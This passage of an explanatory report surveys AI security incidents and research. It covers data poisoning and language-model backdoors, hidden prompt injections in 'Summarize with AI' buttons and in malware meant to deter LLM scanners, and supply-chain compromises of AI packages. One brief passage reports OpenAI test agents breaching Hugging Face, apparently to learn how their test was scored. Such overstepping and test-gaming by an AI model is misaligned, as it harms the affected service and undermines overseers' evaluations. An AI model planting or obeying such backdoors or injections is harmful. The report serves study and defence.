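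Techno-Science adds that the experiment does not show that all AI providers disclose conversations. Moore recommends that companies run models on their own computers where they can, and otherwise deal directly with a large provider. Dragos sells security products, which is a reason to read its more sweeping language with some care. But the removal of three providers and the three published notices are good independent signs that the problem was real.

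### How much people type in

The damage from a stolen prompt depends on what was in it. In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) studied how ordinary people use chatbots. In June and July 2024, they screened 3,270 British adults, representative in age, gender and ethnicity, and found that about a third used a chatbot at least once a week. The 906 regular users in the final sample answered questions about their habits, and 601 of them used chatbots at work.

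Most respondents said they did not share sensitive data, and half said they removed sensitive details before sending a prompt. A few said they had shared very sensitive data such as passwords. Most did not know that providers could use their conversations for training or that users could opt out. These answers are self-reported, and someone who has pasted a client's file into a chatbot against company rules may not admit it, even anonymously.

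The company Harmonic Security examined a million prompts and 20,000 files that people sent to 300 AI tools between April and June 2025. It found sensitive information in 4.4% of the prompts and 22% of the files, according to Axios' *Workers are spilling secrets to chatbots* (2025). At about one sensitive prompt in 23, an employee who uses a chatbot all day could easily send several a week.

The two results can both be true if a minority of users send most of the sensitive material, or if people don't think of a customer list or a piece of source code as sensitive. Harmonic also benefits from defining sensitive data broadly, because it sells tools that stop such leaks. Uploaded files deserve more attention than they usually get, because people can rephrase a question to leave out a name but tend to upload a document whole.

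### Whether criminals have used the attacks on the list

There seems to be no detailed public account of a criminal using membership inference or model inversion against a deployed system. None of the incidents that practitioners described in detail to Grosse and colleagues involved either attack, and the one case that Raff and colleagues labelled as inversion was actually evasion.

IBM's 2026 figures include an average loss from model inversion, so some organizations must have reported it, which seems to contradict this. But IBM does not describe the incidents, and practitioners often use these terms loosely. A security manager who found customer records in a chatbot's answers might well tick "model inversion" even if the chatbot had looked them up in a database.

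At least one plaintiff has extracted memorized text from a deployed model to support a lawsuit. When The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, it submitted examples of GPT-4 repeating its articles almost word for word. OpenAI objected that the newspaper had used deceptive prompts that broke the company's terms of use. Because the articles were already published, the harm at issue was copyright infringement rather than the disclosure of secrets.

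Victims could easily have missed such attacks, but attackers also have little economic reason to attempt them. Membership inference reveals only whether a record the attacker already holds was in the training data, and at realistic base rates most of its positive results are wrong. DeepSeek's open database, by contrast, exposed whole conversations and working keys to anyone who found it.

The organizations that feared for their data in 2020 were therefore right that AI systems would leak it, but the options they could vote for described an unusual way for that to happen. The type of leak affects which defenses help. Rounding a model's confidence scores makes membership inference harder but doesn't protect an open database or a reseller's logs. Keeping fewer logs and removing passwords and names from prompts before sending them outside the organization would have reduced the losses in most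 of the cases above. Attacks through the model itself matter more for a hospital that lets outsiders query a model trained on its patients' records, because the model's answers may be the only part of the system those outsiders can reach.

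## Poisoned training data from third parties

Poisoning got the most votes in Microsoft's 2020 interviews, and Kumar and colleagues thought the chatbot Tay was part of the reason. The two studies that did most to show how easily an outsider could poison a large model came later, in 2023 and 2025.

### What happened to Tay

Microsoft launched Tay, an experimental chatbot for Americans aged 18 to 24, on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and withdrew it within a day. Microsoft had promised it would get smarter the more people talked to it. According to a retrospective in the AI Incident Database, a few hours after the launch someone on the message board 4chan posted a link to Tay's account and urged others to flood it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic messages. Tay was soon tweeting similar things.

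Two days after Tay's launch, Peter Lee, a vice president at Microsoft Research, apologized in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability, which he did not explain, and said Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but overlooked this one. A spokesperson told eWeek that users had abused Tay's "commenting skills", which sounds more like misuse of a feature than corrupted training. But Microsoft's first statement suggested that learning was involved: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate".

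The best early evidence comes from The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016), which searched more than 96,000 tweets by the chatbot, Tay. Many of the worst repeated users' words, because anyone could dictate a tweet by telling Tay to "repeat after me". Tay also posted offensive tweets that no user had dictated. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism." Within 15 hours, it both called feminism a cancer and said it loved feminism.

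The copied tweets are closer to prompt injection than to poisoning in the sense used here, because repeating input on command involves no learning. The unprompted tweets may have come from what users taught Tay that day, but Microsoft had also built Tay from public data, and a crude language model can produce an absurd sentence about Hitler without being taught to by trolls.

MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI nevertheless classifies the whole incident as poisoning. According to its entry on Tay, reproduced by PromptRiskDB, the "repeat after me" commands skewed the bot's dataset, and Tay later repeated the language to innocent users. That could be right if Tay trained on its own conversations, as the 2020 threat matrix by MITRE and Microsoft claims in a copy on Hack Liberty's *Case Studies Page*. But neither these accounts nor Microsoft's apology specifies how many of the offensive tweets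 resulted from learning.

Executives remembered Tay because the failure was public and embarrassing, happened to one of the world's largest software companies, and could be understood without any knowledge of machine learning. Consultants have kept repeating the simplest version of the story. Deloitte, for example, uses Tay to warn clients about poisoning and writes that trolls could "retrain" the bot.

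### How outsiders' data gets into a model

Tay took in users' messages directly, but most companies depend on outside data in less obvious ways. A company that trains a large language model copies text from billions of web pages, so anyone who publishes a page may contribute to the training data. A smaller company may download a public dataset that someone else collected. The 2023 survey of access found that even companies that keep their training data closed often take some of it from public sources.

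Companies also hire people to label images or write model answers. These workers have more influence over each example than the author of a web page, because the company has already decided to train on whatever they produce. One respondent in the earlier survey of 139 practitioners described a partner company's labellers sabotaging the work. User feedback is the fourth route. Mail services learn from the "not spam" button, and chatbot developers learn from users' ratings of answers. An attacker needs many accounts, because one user's feedback is a tiny share of the total.

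### Control of a dataset for $60

Hundreds of papers had studied how poisoned data affects a model, but most assumed that the attacker could get it into the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined whether an attacker could do so in practice.

Many public image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, because storing and distributing the images themselves would be expensive and legally risky. Each user downloads the images from those addresses, sometimes years after the curators saw them. By then some of the domains have expired, and anyone who buys one can choose what future users download from it. Carlini and colleagues found that control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large datasets of captioned images, would have cost $60.

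In LAION-400M, 0.01% is about 40,000 images. To test what an attacker could do with such control, the researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of the dataset and trained a model on it. In 60% of attempts, the model gave a chosen picture the wrong label the attacker wanted. The $60 would not quite cover this attack, because it required images with suitable captions, for which the researchers allowed up to $1,000.

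They also studied Wikipedia, which many language models train on. Volunteers usually remove vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots, and an edit made just before a snapshot can remain there permanently. The researchers estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles. They made no edits to test this, and they expected blocked accounts and editing limits to keep a real attacker well below that figure.

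Carlini and colleagues also made a rare attempt to find out whether anyone had already used this attack. They looked for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. One dataset had a single match, which belonged to a domain speculator who was showing advertisements, and LAION-400M had none. This is fairly good evidence that nobody had used this method on these two datasets by 2022, but it doesn't cover other methods.

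After the researchers warned the maintainers, six of the datasets began to publish checksums so that users can discard any picture that has changed. However, this also discards many harmless pictures. Of the 2.9 million pictures still online from one 2018 dataset, only 1.1 million matched their original checksums, and website owners had simply resized or re-encoded most of the others.

### Why a fixed number of documents matters

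The usual assumption was that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of a language model's training text to poison it. That would protect the largest models, because they train on the most text. A team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025).

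The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Larger models got proportionally more text, as is standard. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training text, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. A successful backdoor would make the model produce gibberish after the phrase and write normally otherwise.

One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. If the percentage were what mattered, the attacker would have needed far more documents for the larger model:

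| Training text | Documents needed if the share must stay at 0.0035% | Documents that worked |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600 million weights) | 250 | 250 |
| 260 billion tokens (13 billion weights) | about 5,400 | 250 |
| 15 trillion tokens (roughly what Meta used for Llama 3) | about 310,000 | not tested |

One person with a language model could write 250 web pages in an afternoon, but getting 310,000 into a training set would take a large, organized effort. Nobody has published a poisoning experiment on a model of the size in the last row.

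The pattern also held in fine-tuning, where the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

Anthropic says that the main experiment used a simple, low-stakes behaviour and that more harmful ones may be harder to plant. It also points out that an attacker's main difficulty was always getting any page into the training data, because someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could simply make it longer. The study therefore rules out an obstacle that may not have been the biggest one, and an attacker still has to get past the filters that developers use to select text.

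### Whether the planted behaviour survives later training

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a much more dangerous behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer, and planted a backdoor that would make the model download and run an attacker's program. The data for the further training was all clean.

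The backdoor survived with 0.1% of the original text poisoned. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path containing a particular company's name, the largest model (4 billion weights) issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of test requests, and the smallest (600 million weights) did so for 13.1%. When the trigger was an unusual string of characters, even the largest model did so for only 10.5%. The poisoned models scored about the same as clean ones on ordinary benchmarks, so a customer who ran those tests would have had no reason to suspect a backdoor.

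The 0.1% share is a generous assumption, since it amounts to 100 million tokens, about 240 times as many as in the 250 documents. Hu and colleagues report that the attack still had a success rate above zero on the largest model at 0.0005%, which is 500,000 tokens and close to the amount in the earlier study. But they report only that the rate was above zero, and each low-dose result comes from a single training run.

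Clean training can also remove a backdoor. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that poisoning about 90 of 4,500 examples that taught models to refuse harmful requests planted a backdoor during fine-tuning, but a later round of clean training on human preferences switched it off. This may be because the clean round also covered harmful requests, and so trained directly against the planted behaviour. If so, a developer can't count on routine training to remove a backdoor on a subject the training doesn't cover.

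### Poisoning outside the laboratory

The clearest malicious cases involve spam. Elie Bursztein, who led Google's research on abuse, wrote in 2018 that advanced spammers regularly reported huge numbers of their own messages as "not spam" to mislead Gmail's filter. He counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. The filter learns from such reports, so these attacks targeted its training data. Google evidently noticed the attacks, and Bursztein did not say that any of them did lasting damage.

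MITRE also lists a 2020 case in which someone uploaded many slightly altered copies of one ransomware program to VirusTotal, where security companies share suspicious files. According to PromptRiskDB's copy of the entry, researchers at McAfee noticed the unusual volume and traced the copies to a tool that rewrites code automatically. Some of the copies could not run, but VirusTotal still labeled them as the same ransomware family. A detector trained on those files might have learned to flag harmless ones, but the entry does not identify any detector that did.

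Propaganda aimed at chatbots has attracted more attention. The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims in dozens of languages. Because the sites have few human readers, some researchers suspected that they were really meant for AI crawlers. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and sells its data to AI developers, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in about a third of its tests.

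NewsGuard's results mostly point to retrieval, where a chatbot searches the web at the time of use and summarizes what it finds. Some of the answers linked directly to the network's articles, which a model working only from its weights could not reliably do. Alyukov and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* that August. Only about 5% of the answers in their test repeated the disinformation, mainly on obscure subjects for which a search turned up little else. The network's pages may well be in some companies' training data too, but no one has publicly shown that they changed a model's weights. The distinction matters because a developer can block a website from search results in minutes but would have to retrain a model to remove what it had learned.

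Microsoft's security researchers found a commercial version that also works only when the model is in use. They identified 31 companies whose "Summarize with AI" buttons contained hidden instructions for the user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft calls this "AI Recommendation Poisoning", but by the definitions used here it is prompt injection with a lasting effect, because the instructions are saved in the assistant's stored notes about one user and don't change the model's weights.

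Nightshade, a tool that a University of Chicago team released in January 2024, is meant to let artists poison the training of image generators. It makes barely noticeable changes to a picture that cause a generator trained on it to learn the wrong thing, such as that a dog looks like a cat. In the team's experiments, fewer than 100 altered pictures could corrupt how a model depicts one subject. People downloaded the tool 250,000 times in its first five days. It is an unusually close match for the small perturbations studied in academic research, because an artist who wants to sell a picture can't change it much.

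No AI company has reported damage from Nightshade, though few would want to disclose it. In 2025 other researchers presented LightShed, a program that recognized Nightshade's changes in almost every test picture and could remove them. Artists who use Nightshade are arguably defending their work rather than attacking anyone, since the poison affects only those who train on it.

In January 2026, The Register described a more openly hostile project, Poison Fountain, whose anonymous organizers ask website owners to serve faulty text to AI companies' crawlers. The project's effect on any model is unknown.

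Public records probably omit some successful poisoning attacks. A backdoor stays hidden until someone supplies the trigger, and a company that finds bad data in its training set may delete it without investigating who put it there.

### The guidance of May 2025

Governments took the research seriously even without a major incident. On 22 May 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA announced NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint advice for defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. The FBI and counterpart agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom also joined in issuing it.

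The agencies tell organizations to check third-party data before accepting it, sign it digitally on arrival and keep a record of every later change. Users of datasets that consist of web addresses should compare each download with a published checksum and discard anything that doesn't match. They also advise asking suppliers of datasets and models to certify that their products contain no known compromised data. For text or images scraped from the open web, where no trusted original exists, the agencies suggest relying only on material that appears on many different sites. An organization that lacks the resources for these checks should avoid web-crawled datasets.

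Most of this is ordinary record-keeping, and it would stop someone from tampering with a dataset after it was published. It does much less against a page that was malicious from the start, because a signature only proves that nobody has changed the page since it was signed. NSA and its partners admit that they can't yet prescribe a precise way to filter poison out of web-scale data.

As evidence that outsiders can poison such data, they cite the $60 price and the 6.5% of Wikipedia from Carlini and colleagues. They leave out the researchers' warning that account blocks and editing limits would probably keep a real attacker below 6.5%, and they don't name any actual poisoning incident.

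Some of the advice has also held up poorly. The agencies suggest adding clean data to "outnumber" a few poisoned examples. Five months later, Souly and colleagues found that 20 times as much clean text did not help when the number of poisoned documents stayed the same. Further training on clean text alone did gradually weaken one of their backdoors. The agencies also say that an abrupt change in a model's performance suggests an attack, while a gradual one suggests the world has changed. Checking for abrupt changes could reveal crude sabotage, but the poisoned models that Hu and colleagues built performed normally until the trigger appeared.

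### What poisoning's first place rested on

Actual attacks were a weak basis for ranking poisoning first in 2020. Bursztein had already described the campaigns against Gmail, but they threatened a kind of system that few organizations run, and Google seems to have handled them. Research on feasibility was not a much stronger basis, since most of it assumed that attackers already had the access they would need. Tay is therefore the most likely single influence, particularly as Microsoft's list of attacks used it as an example.

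Tay can't be the whole explanation, however, because respondents also named poisoning more often than any other attack in the unprompted answers that Grosse and colleagues collected. Even people who had never heard of an attack could reason that a model is only as trustworthy as its training data.

The later experiments made the fear more reasonable, but mainly for organizations that train on web data or learn from the public's feedback. A hospital that trains a small model on its own clinical records has little reason to worry about an attacker buying expired domains for $60. Raff and colleagues called poisoning unrealistic in the same year that Carlini and colleagues called it practical, and both could be right about different systems. Many companies now build on a large model trained by a supplier instead of training their own. They can't inspect the billions of pages it was trained on,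 so for them poisoning is mostly a question of which supplier to trust.

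## Compromised packages, model files and servers

A company that builds on someone else's model has to trust the supplier's software as well as its training data. A typical machine-learning project installs dozens of outside packages, opens model files from public websites and runs on servers that hold passwords and costly processors. An attacker can compromise any of these without knowing machine learning.

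### Packages fetched by name

Programmers install packages for Python, the main language of machine learning, with a tool called pip. They type a name, and pip downloads that package and any others it needs from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public site where anyone can publish. Pip normally takes the newest version unless someone has specified another. An attacker can therefore publish malicious code under a name that people already use, or steal the login of someone who publishes a popular package.

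In December 2022, an attacker distributed code under the name of a package from PyTorch, one of the frameworks that Microsoft's interviewees had trusted in 2020. PyTorch published experimental "nightly" versions on its own site, along with torchtriton, a package they needed. The attacker uploaded a different package called torchtriton to PyPI. PyTorch later explained that pip gave the PyPI package precedence, so people who used pip to install the nightly version on Linux between 25 and 30 December got the attacker's code. The stable version was unaffected.

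The code could upload the names of the computer and its user, private login keys, up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder, and environment variables (settings that often include passwords). According to PyTorch's notice, the malicious program ran only when someone's own code imported the package, which PyTorch did not do by default. BleepingComputer reported more than 2,300 downloads, but many of the people who downloaded the package may have lost nothing. Wiz (2022) reported that the package's creator claimed to have had no malicious intent and to have deleted the data. Outsiders can't check these claims, and a harmless demonstration probably would not have needed people's private keys.

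Two years later an attacker got into the automated system that builds and publishes the package of Ultralytics, a company known for its object-recognition models. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) traces the first two malicious versions to that build system and the next two to an old publishing token (a password for programs) that nobody had revoked, so the attacker did not need a flaw in PyPI.

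Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024) found in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* that three of the four malicious versions made victims' computers mine cryptocurrency for the attacker. The other sent the attacker the victim's environment variables. The four versions were available for more than 12 hours between 4 and 7 December. Some users of Colab, Google's service for running code online, learned of the attack when Google banned them for suspected abuse.

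Schulz and colleagues, who work for HiddenLayer, could read some of the data the attacker had collected because it went to a free web service. The service kept only the first 100 requests from each operating system, and Linux computers reached that limit in 43 seconds. Each run of the malicious code sent two requests, so those 100 requests came from only 50 runs. By HiddenLayer's breakdown, 44 of the runs were on GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs for programmers, and the requests came from 24 internet addresses. The speed therefore mostly reflects how often automated systems reinstall a popular package, rather than a large number of victims.

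### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

The LiteLLM package lets a program switch between models from different companies, so it often has access to the keys for all of them. It had more than 95 million downloads a month when attackers compromised it on 24 March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise* (2026). This is probably the most consequential of the year's attacks on AI packages with good public evidence.

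The attack seems to have started with Trivy, a vulnerability scanner that LiteLLM's build system ran automatically. Trivy's owner, Aqua, disclosed a breach on 1 March but did not cancel all the old passwords at the same time. Aqua thinks the intruder may have used one that still worked to steal the new ones. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) reports that the criminal group TeamPCP then compromised Trivy on 19 March, tools from another security company, Checkmarx, on 23 March, and LiteLLM on 24 March. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) confirms that the Trivy compromise exposed a publishing token.

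TeamPCP uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI. The code searched for login keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, and tried to spread to other machines in the same cluster. The second version ran whenever Python started, even if nobody was using LiteLLM.

A programming error exposed the attack by making the malware launch copies of itself until the computer crashed (Trend Micro, 2026). Callum McMahon, a research scientist whose machine it had disrupted, was the first to report it. Without the error, the attack might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

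Reports differ on how long the attack lasted. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the packages were available for about 40 minutes. lilMONSTER (2026), a small-business security blog that relays PyPI's report, gives 2 hours and 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads for the two packages hit in the same campaign, LiteLLM and Telnyx. At its usual rate of about 132,000 downloads an hour, LiteLLM would have had 88,000 in 40 minutes and 334,000 in the longer period. If most of the 119,000 were for LiteLLM, the longer period fits better, since many users had locked their installs to an older version and would not have received the malicious ones. This is only a rough check, because downloads vary through the day.

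Customers who ran LiteLLM's official container image (a bundle of the program and everything it needs to run) were not affected, because the image specified exact package versions. People could also have installed the malware without choosing LiteLLM, because other AI packages depend on it.

OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) adds that the attack affected 434,000 software pipelines. An AI wrote that summary, and the figures measure exposure rather than loss. Brett Leatherman of the FBI predicted that stolen credentials would lead to more intrusions and extortion in the following weeks. At least one company, Mercor, which recruits experts to help train AI models, told TechCrunch that it had been a victim of an attack tied to LiteLLM.

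### Signed malware and a hijacked Microsoft package

LiteLLM tightened its release process after March, adding isolated build environments and cryptographic signatures on its container images. But on 21 October attackers used stolen login tokens for GitHub, where LiteLLM keeps its code, to submit and approve malicious packages, according to *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026). LiteLLM (2026) admits that its own pipeline then built, signed and published the malware, so a customer who checked the signature would have found it genuine.

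Less than a month later, on 17 November, someone published two malicious versions of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building AI agents. Like the LiteLLM malware, they stole credentials as soon as Python started. They also tried to request new access tokens from cloud services, so replacing the stolen credentials would not have been enough. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that the attacker could still publish after PyPI had quarantined the first version.

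PyPI removed the first of the two versions after 31 minutes and the second after about eight. TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (2026) estimates about 150 downloads, based on the package's usual rate of 287 an hour, although it says earlier that the attacker spread malware to "hundreds of thousands of developers". The estimate covers only the first 31 minutes. Including the second period brings it to about 190, which is still tiny compared with LiteLLM, and nobody has confirmed any losses.

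Attackers have also adapted to defenders who use AI. SC Media's *Mini Shai-Hulud ‘Hades’ variant affects 23 PyPI package versions* reports that one group hid its malware in genuine biology packages and in new ones with AI-themed names. The group put a request for help with biological and nuclear weapons at the top of the malicious code, a prompt injection apparently meant to make a language model refuse to examine the file. Ordinary scanners can still catch the malware because they don't follow instructions.

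### Why opening a model file can run a program

A model file consists mostly of numbers, but it can be dangerous if it uses pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, which PyTorch has long used for models. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved object. For a model, these might amount to "make a table of this shape and fill it with these numbers".

Pickle's designers wanted it to save nearly every kind of Python object, so the format allows instructions in a file to call almost any function on the computer. These instructions normally call the function that builds a table of weights, but a malicious file can call one that runs a system command. Python runs the command while it is still reading the file, and the model may then load and work normally.

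In 2022 Hugging Face, which runs the largest public site for sharing models, introduced safetensors, a format that removes this risk by leaving out the instructions. A safetensors file starts with a list of the name, shape and position of each table of weights, and the rest is numbers. The program that opens the file copies those numbers into memory. An attacker can choose any numbers, but none of them will make the program call a function.

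Those numbers can still contain a backdoor, so a safe format doesn't show how the model will behave. Some models also need their own program code, which the user has to download and trust separately. Someone has to open the old pickle file to convert it, too. *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, a newsletter article, describes HiddenLayer's finding that a malicious PyTorch model could hijack the service that Hugging Face used for such conversions.

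PyTorch has tried to make pickle itself safer. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, it has by default refused instructions that are not on an approved list. That release also fixed a flaw that had let a specially made file bypass the restriction, which had previously been optional.

### Malicious models, tests and false alarms

In early 2024 the security company JFrog reported about 100 models on Hugging Face with malicious functions. *Malicious AI models on Hugging Face backdoor users’ machines* (Vumetric, 2024) quotes JFrog as saying that the count "excludes false positives". But *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices* (Ars Technica, 2024) reports that JFrog considered only ten of the models truly malicious. Most of the others seemed to be harmless demonstrations by researchers or curious users. Both statements can be true, because a scanner can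 correctly flag a file that runs hidden code even if the person who uploaded it meant no harm.

Even the most worrying model may have been made by a researcher, as many of the other flagged models apparently were. It tried to give someone at a remote address control of the victim's computer, and the address belonged to a South Korean research network. Taking control of a stranger's computer this way is a break-in even if a researcher does it. JFrog connected a decoy computer full of fake secrets to see what the operator would do, but it received no commands.

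Later counts vary widely. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a JFrog study that found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models. In April 2025 Protect AI, another security company, reported unsafe or suspicious features in 51,700 models on the same site. Much of what counts as suspicious is harmless. During the Ultralytics attack, scanners flagged some of the company's model files because they used a common Python function. Schulz and colleagues examined the files and found nothing wrong, because the attacker had changed only the program code.

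False alarms are hard to avoid when real attacks are this rare. Suppose a scanner catches every malicious model file and wrongly flags only 1% of the harmless ones. Among 10,000 files, it would find the four malicious ones and raise about 100 false alarms, or about 25 for each malicious file.

None of these reports names an organization that lost money or data by opening a malicious model. Victims may have stayed silent or never noticed, but the hundreds of detections show only that attackers had opportunities to do damage.

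AI agents that OpenAI was testing breached Hugging Face, a central distributor of models, in July 2026, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported, also in August, that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part and that their main aim seemed to be to learn how the test was scored.

### Mining cryptocurrency on other people's clusters

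Training a large model requires many expensive processors working together. Ray, an open-source program from Anyscale, divides the work among them. Anyone who can reach Ray's control interface can run a program on the cluster, and by default Ray did not check their identity.

Anyscale considered this a design choice. Tenable's *CVE-2023-48022* records the company's position that nobody should run Ray outside a strictly controlled network. Many users did so anyway. Security Boulevard's *Hundreds of Clusters Attacked Due to Unpatched Flaw in Ray AI Framework* (2024) explains that many scanning tools did not warn about the flaw because Anyscale disputed that it was a vulnerability.

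Attackers exploited open clusters from September 2023 to March 2024, according to MITRE's *ShadowRay*. Victims included educational, cryptocurrency and biopharmaceutical organizations. The intruders mined cryptocurrency and could read passwords, access tokens and the commands administrators had typed. Oligo Security, which discovered the campaign, called it the first known case of attackers exploiting AI workloads through flaws in AI infrastructure.

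The reported scale depends on what one counts. Oligo wrote that hundreds of companies had exposed themselves to attack, and later that attackers had compromised thousands of servers. VentureBeat reported this as "thousands of companies", which Oligo's figures don't support, since one company can run many servers. Oligo also valued the machines and computing power that might have been affected at almost a billion dollars, but this isn't an estimate of losses, since the owners presumably kept most of the equipment.

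In November 2025, Oligo Security described a second campaign, in which attackers used compromised clusters to find and infect others. By then more than 230,000 Ray servers were reachable from the internet, according to Cyber Security News, a figure that measures exposure rather than break-ins. Anyscale added optional password-like tokens to Ray around the same time, about two years after the first attacks.

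### What is known about the damage

These cases differ greatly in how much harm anyone has shown:

| Case | Time open to victims | Best measure of scale | Harm on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch nightly, 2022 | Up to six days | Over 2,300 downloads | Uploaded files, which the creator claimed to have deleted |
| Hugging Face models, 2024 | Unclear | Ten "truly malicious" models | No named victim |
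| Ultralytics, 2024 | Over 12 hours | 50 Linux runs in 43 seconds | Unwanted mining, stolen settings, banned accounts |
| Ray, first campaign, 2023–2024 | Seven months | Thousands of servers | Mining and exposed credentials |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 40 minutes or about 2½ hours | Up to 119,000 downloads | Stolen credentials and at least one reported intrusion |
| Microsoft Agent Framework, 2026 | 39 minutes | About 190 downloads, estimated | None confirmed |

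Four of the six cases clearly harmed users, if one counts the PyTorch incident, but the public accounts contain little about what happened to particular victims other than Mercor. An attacker may also use a stolen key months later, when nobody connects the damage with a package that was online for an hour.

The attackers mostly took what they could get from any company's servers, such as passwords, keys and computing time. They could also have used access to a cluster to copy a model's weights or tamper with its training data, but that was not the aim of these campaigns. A thief has to find a buyer for a stolen model but can use a cloud password or mined cryptocurrency immediately.

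### What governments advised

On 15 April 2024 the NSA published *Deploying AI Systems Securely* with CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It was for organizations running AI systems developed by someone else. The agencies advised them to control access strictly, divide up their networks, encrypt sensitive data, install updates, keep logs and have outside experts test the system. Almost all of this advice would apply equally to systems that don't use AI, such as payroll software.

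Some of the advice was specific to AI. The agencies recommended isolating the weights from the rest of the system and limiting the ways to reach them. They also advised inspecting imported models in a separate, secure environment before use and scanning them for malicious code. These checks would have given reasonable protection against the malicious files on Hugging Face. Following the ordinary advice about networks would have kept strangers away from the Ray clusters.

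The advice to install updates is harder to apply to packages, because victims of the LiteLLM and Ultralytics attacks got the malware by installing the newest version. A company that installed only versions at least seven days old would have avoided all the malicious packages in the table, which were removed within a week. Waiting also delays fixes for known flaws, so urgent security fixes need an exception. And if everyone waited, no user would discover malware in the first hour because their computer crashed, although security companies also check new packages.

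Later guidance gave the supply chain more attention. The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (January 2025) has a separate supply-chain principle, under which organizations should justify using poorly documented models and retest outside models before relying on them. The agencies' data guidance of May 2025 extended similar checks to training data. The UAE Cyber Security Council (2026) issued a warning within a day of the LiteLLM attack, and it reads like a warning about any other compromised package.

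Advice from people who run software repositories is even more conventional. After the Ultralytics attack, PyPI told publishers to use two-factor authentication, specify exact versions and replace permanent passwords with short-lived ones. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder told Help Net Security that companies should also delete build machines after each job and block connections to unapproved addresses. The malware could still run, but there would be little for it to steal and nowhere to send it.

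### The options that got no votes

None of the 2020 respondents voted for "supply chain" or "software dependencies", but the analyst who called spearphishing and malware the top threat described the later attacks rather well. In those attacks, criminals got in with stolen logins and used malware to steal more logins.

Microsoft's narrow definitions of the two options also fit the later cases poorly. "Supply chain" matches the malicious files on Hugging Face. Apart from the Microsoft package, which was quickly removed, those files have the least evidence of harm of any case in the table. "Software dependencies" comes closest to the Ray attacks, although Anyscale denied there was a bug to exploit. Neither option clearly described criminals taking over a genuine package, as they did with LiteLLM.

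Compromised software is the category with the best-documented attack methods. Anyone can examine a malicious package, and three competing security companies analysed the one that misused Microsoft's name. PyPI records when each version appeared, and victims such as LiteLLM published detailed accounts. By comparison, most evidence of distillation is in the private logs of the companies making the accusations.

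The consequences of these attacks are much less well documented. In HiddenLayer's survey, 35% cited malware in public repositories as a source of AI-related breaches, but far too few victims have been publicly named to check that figure. The attacks themselves are well documented, but that doesn't prove they are the most common.
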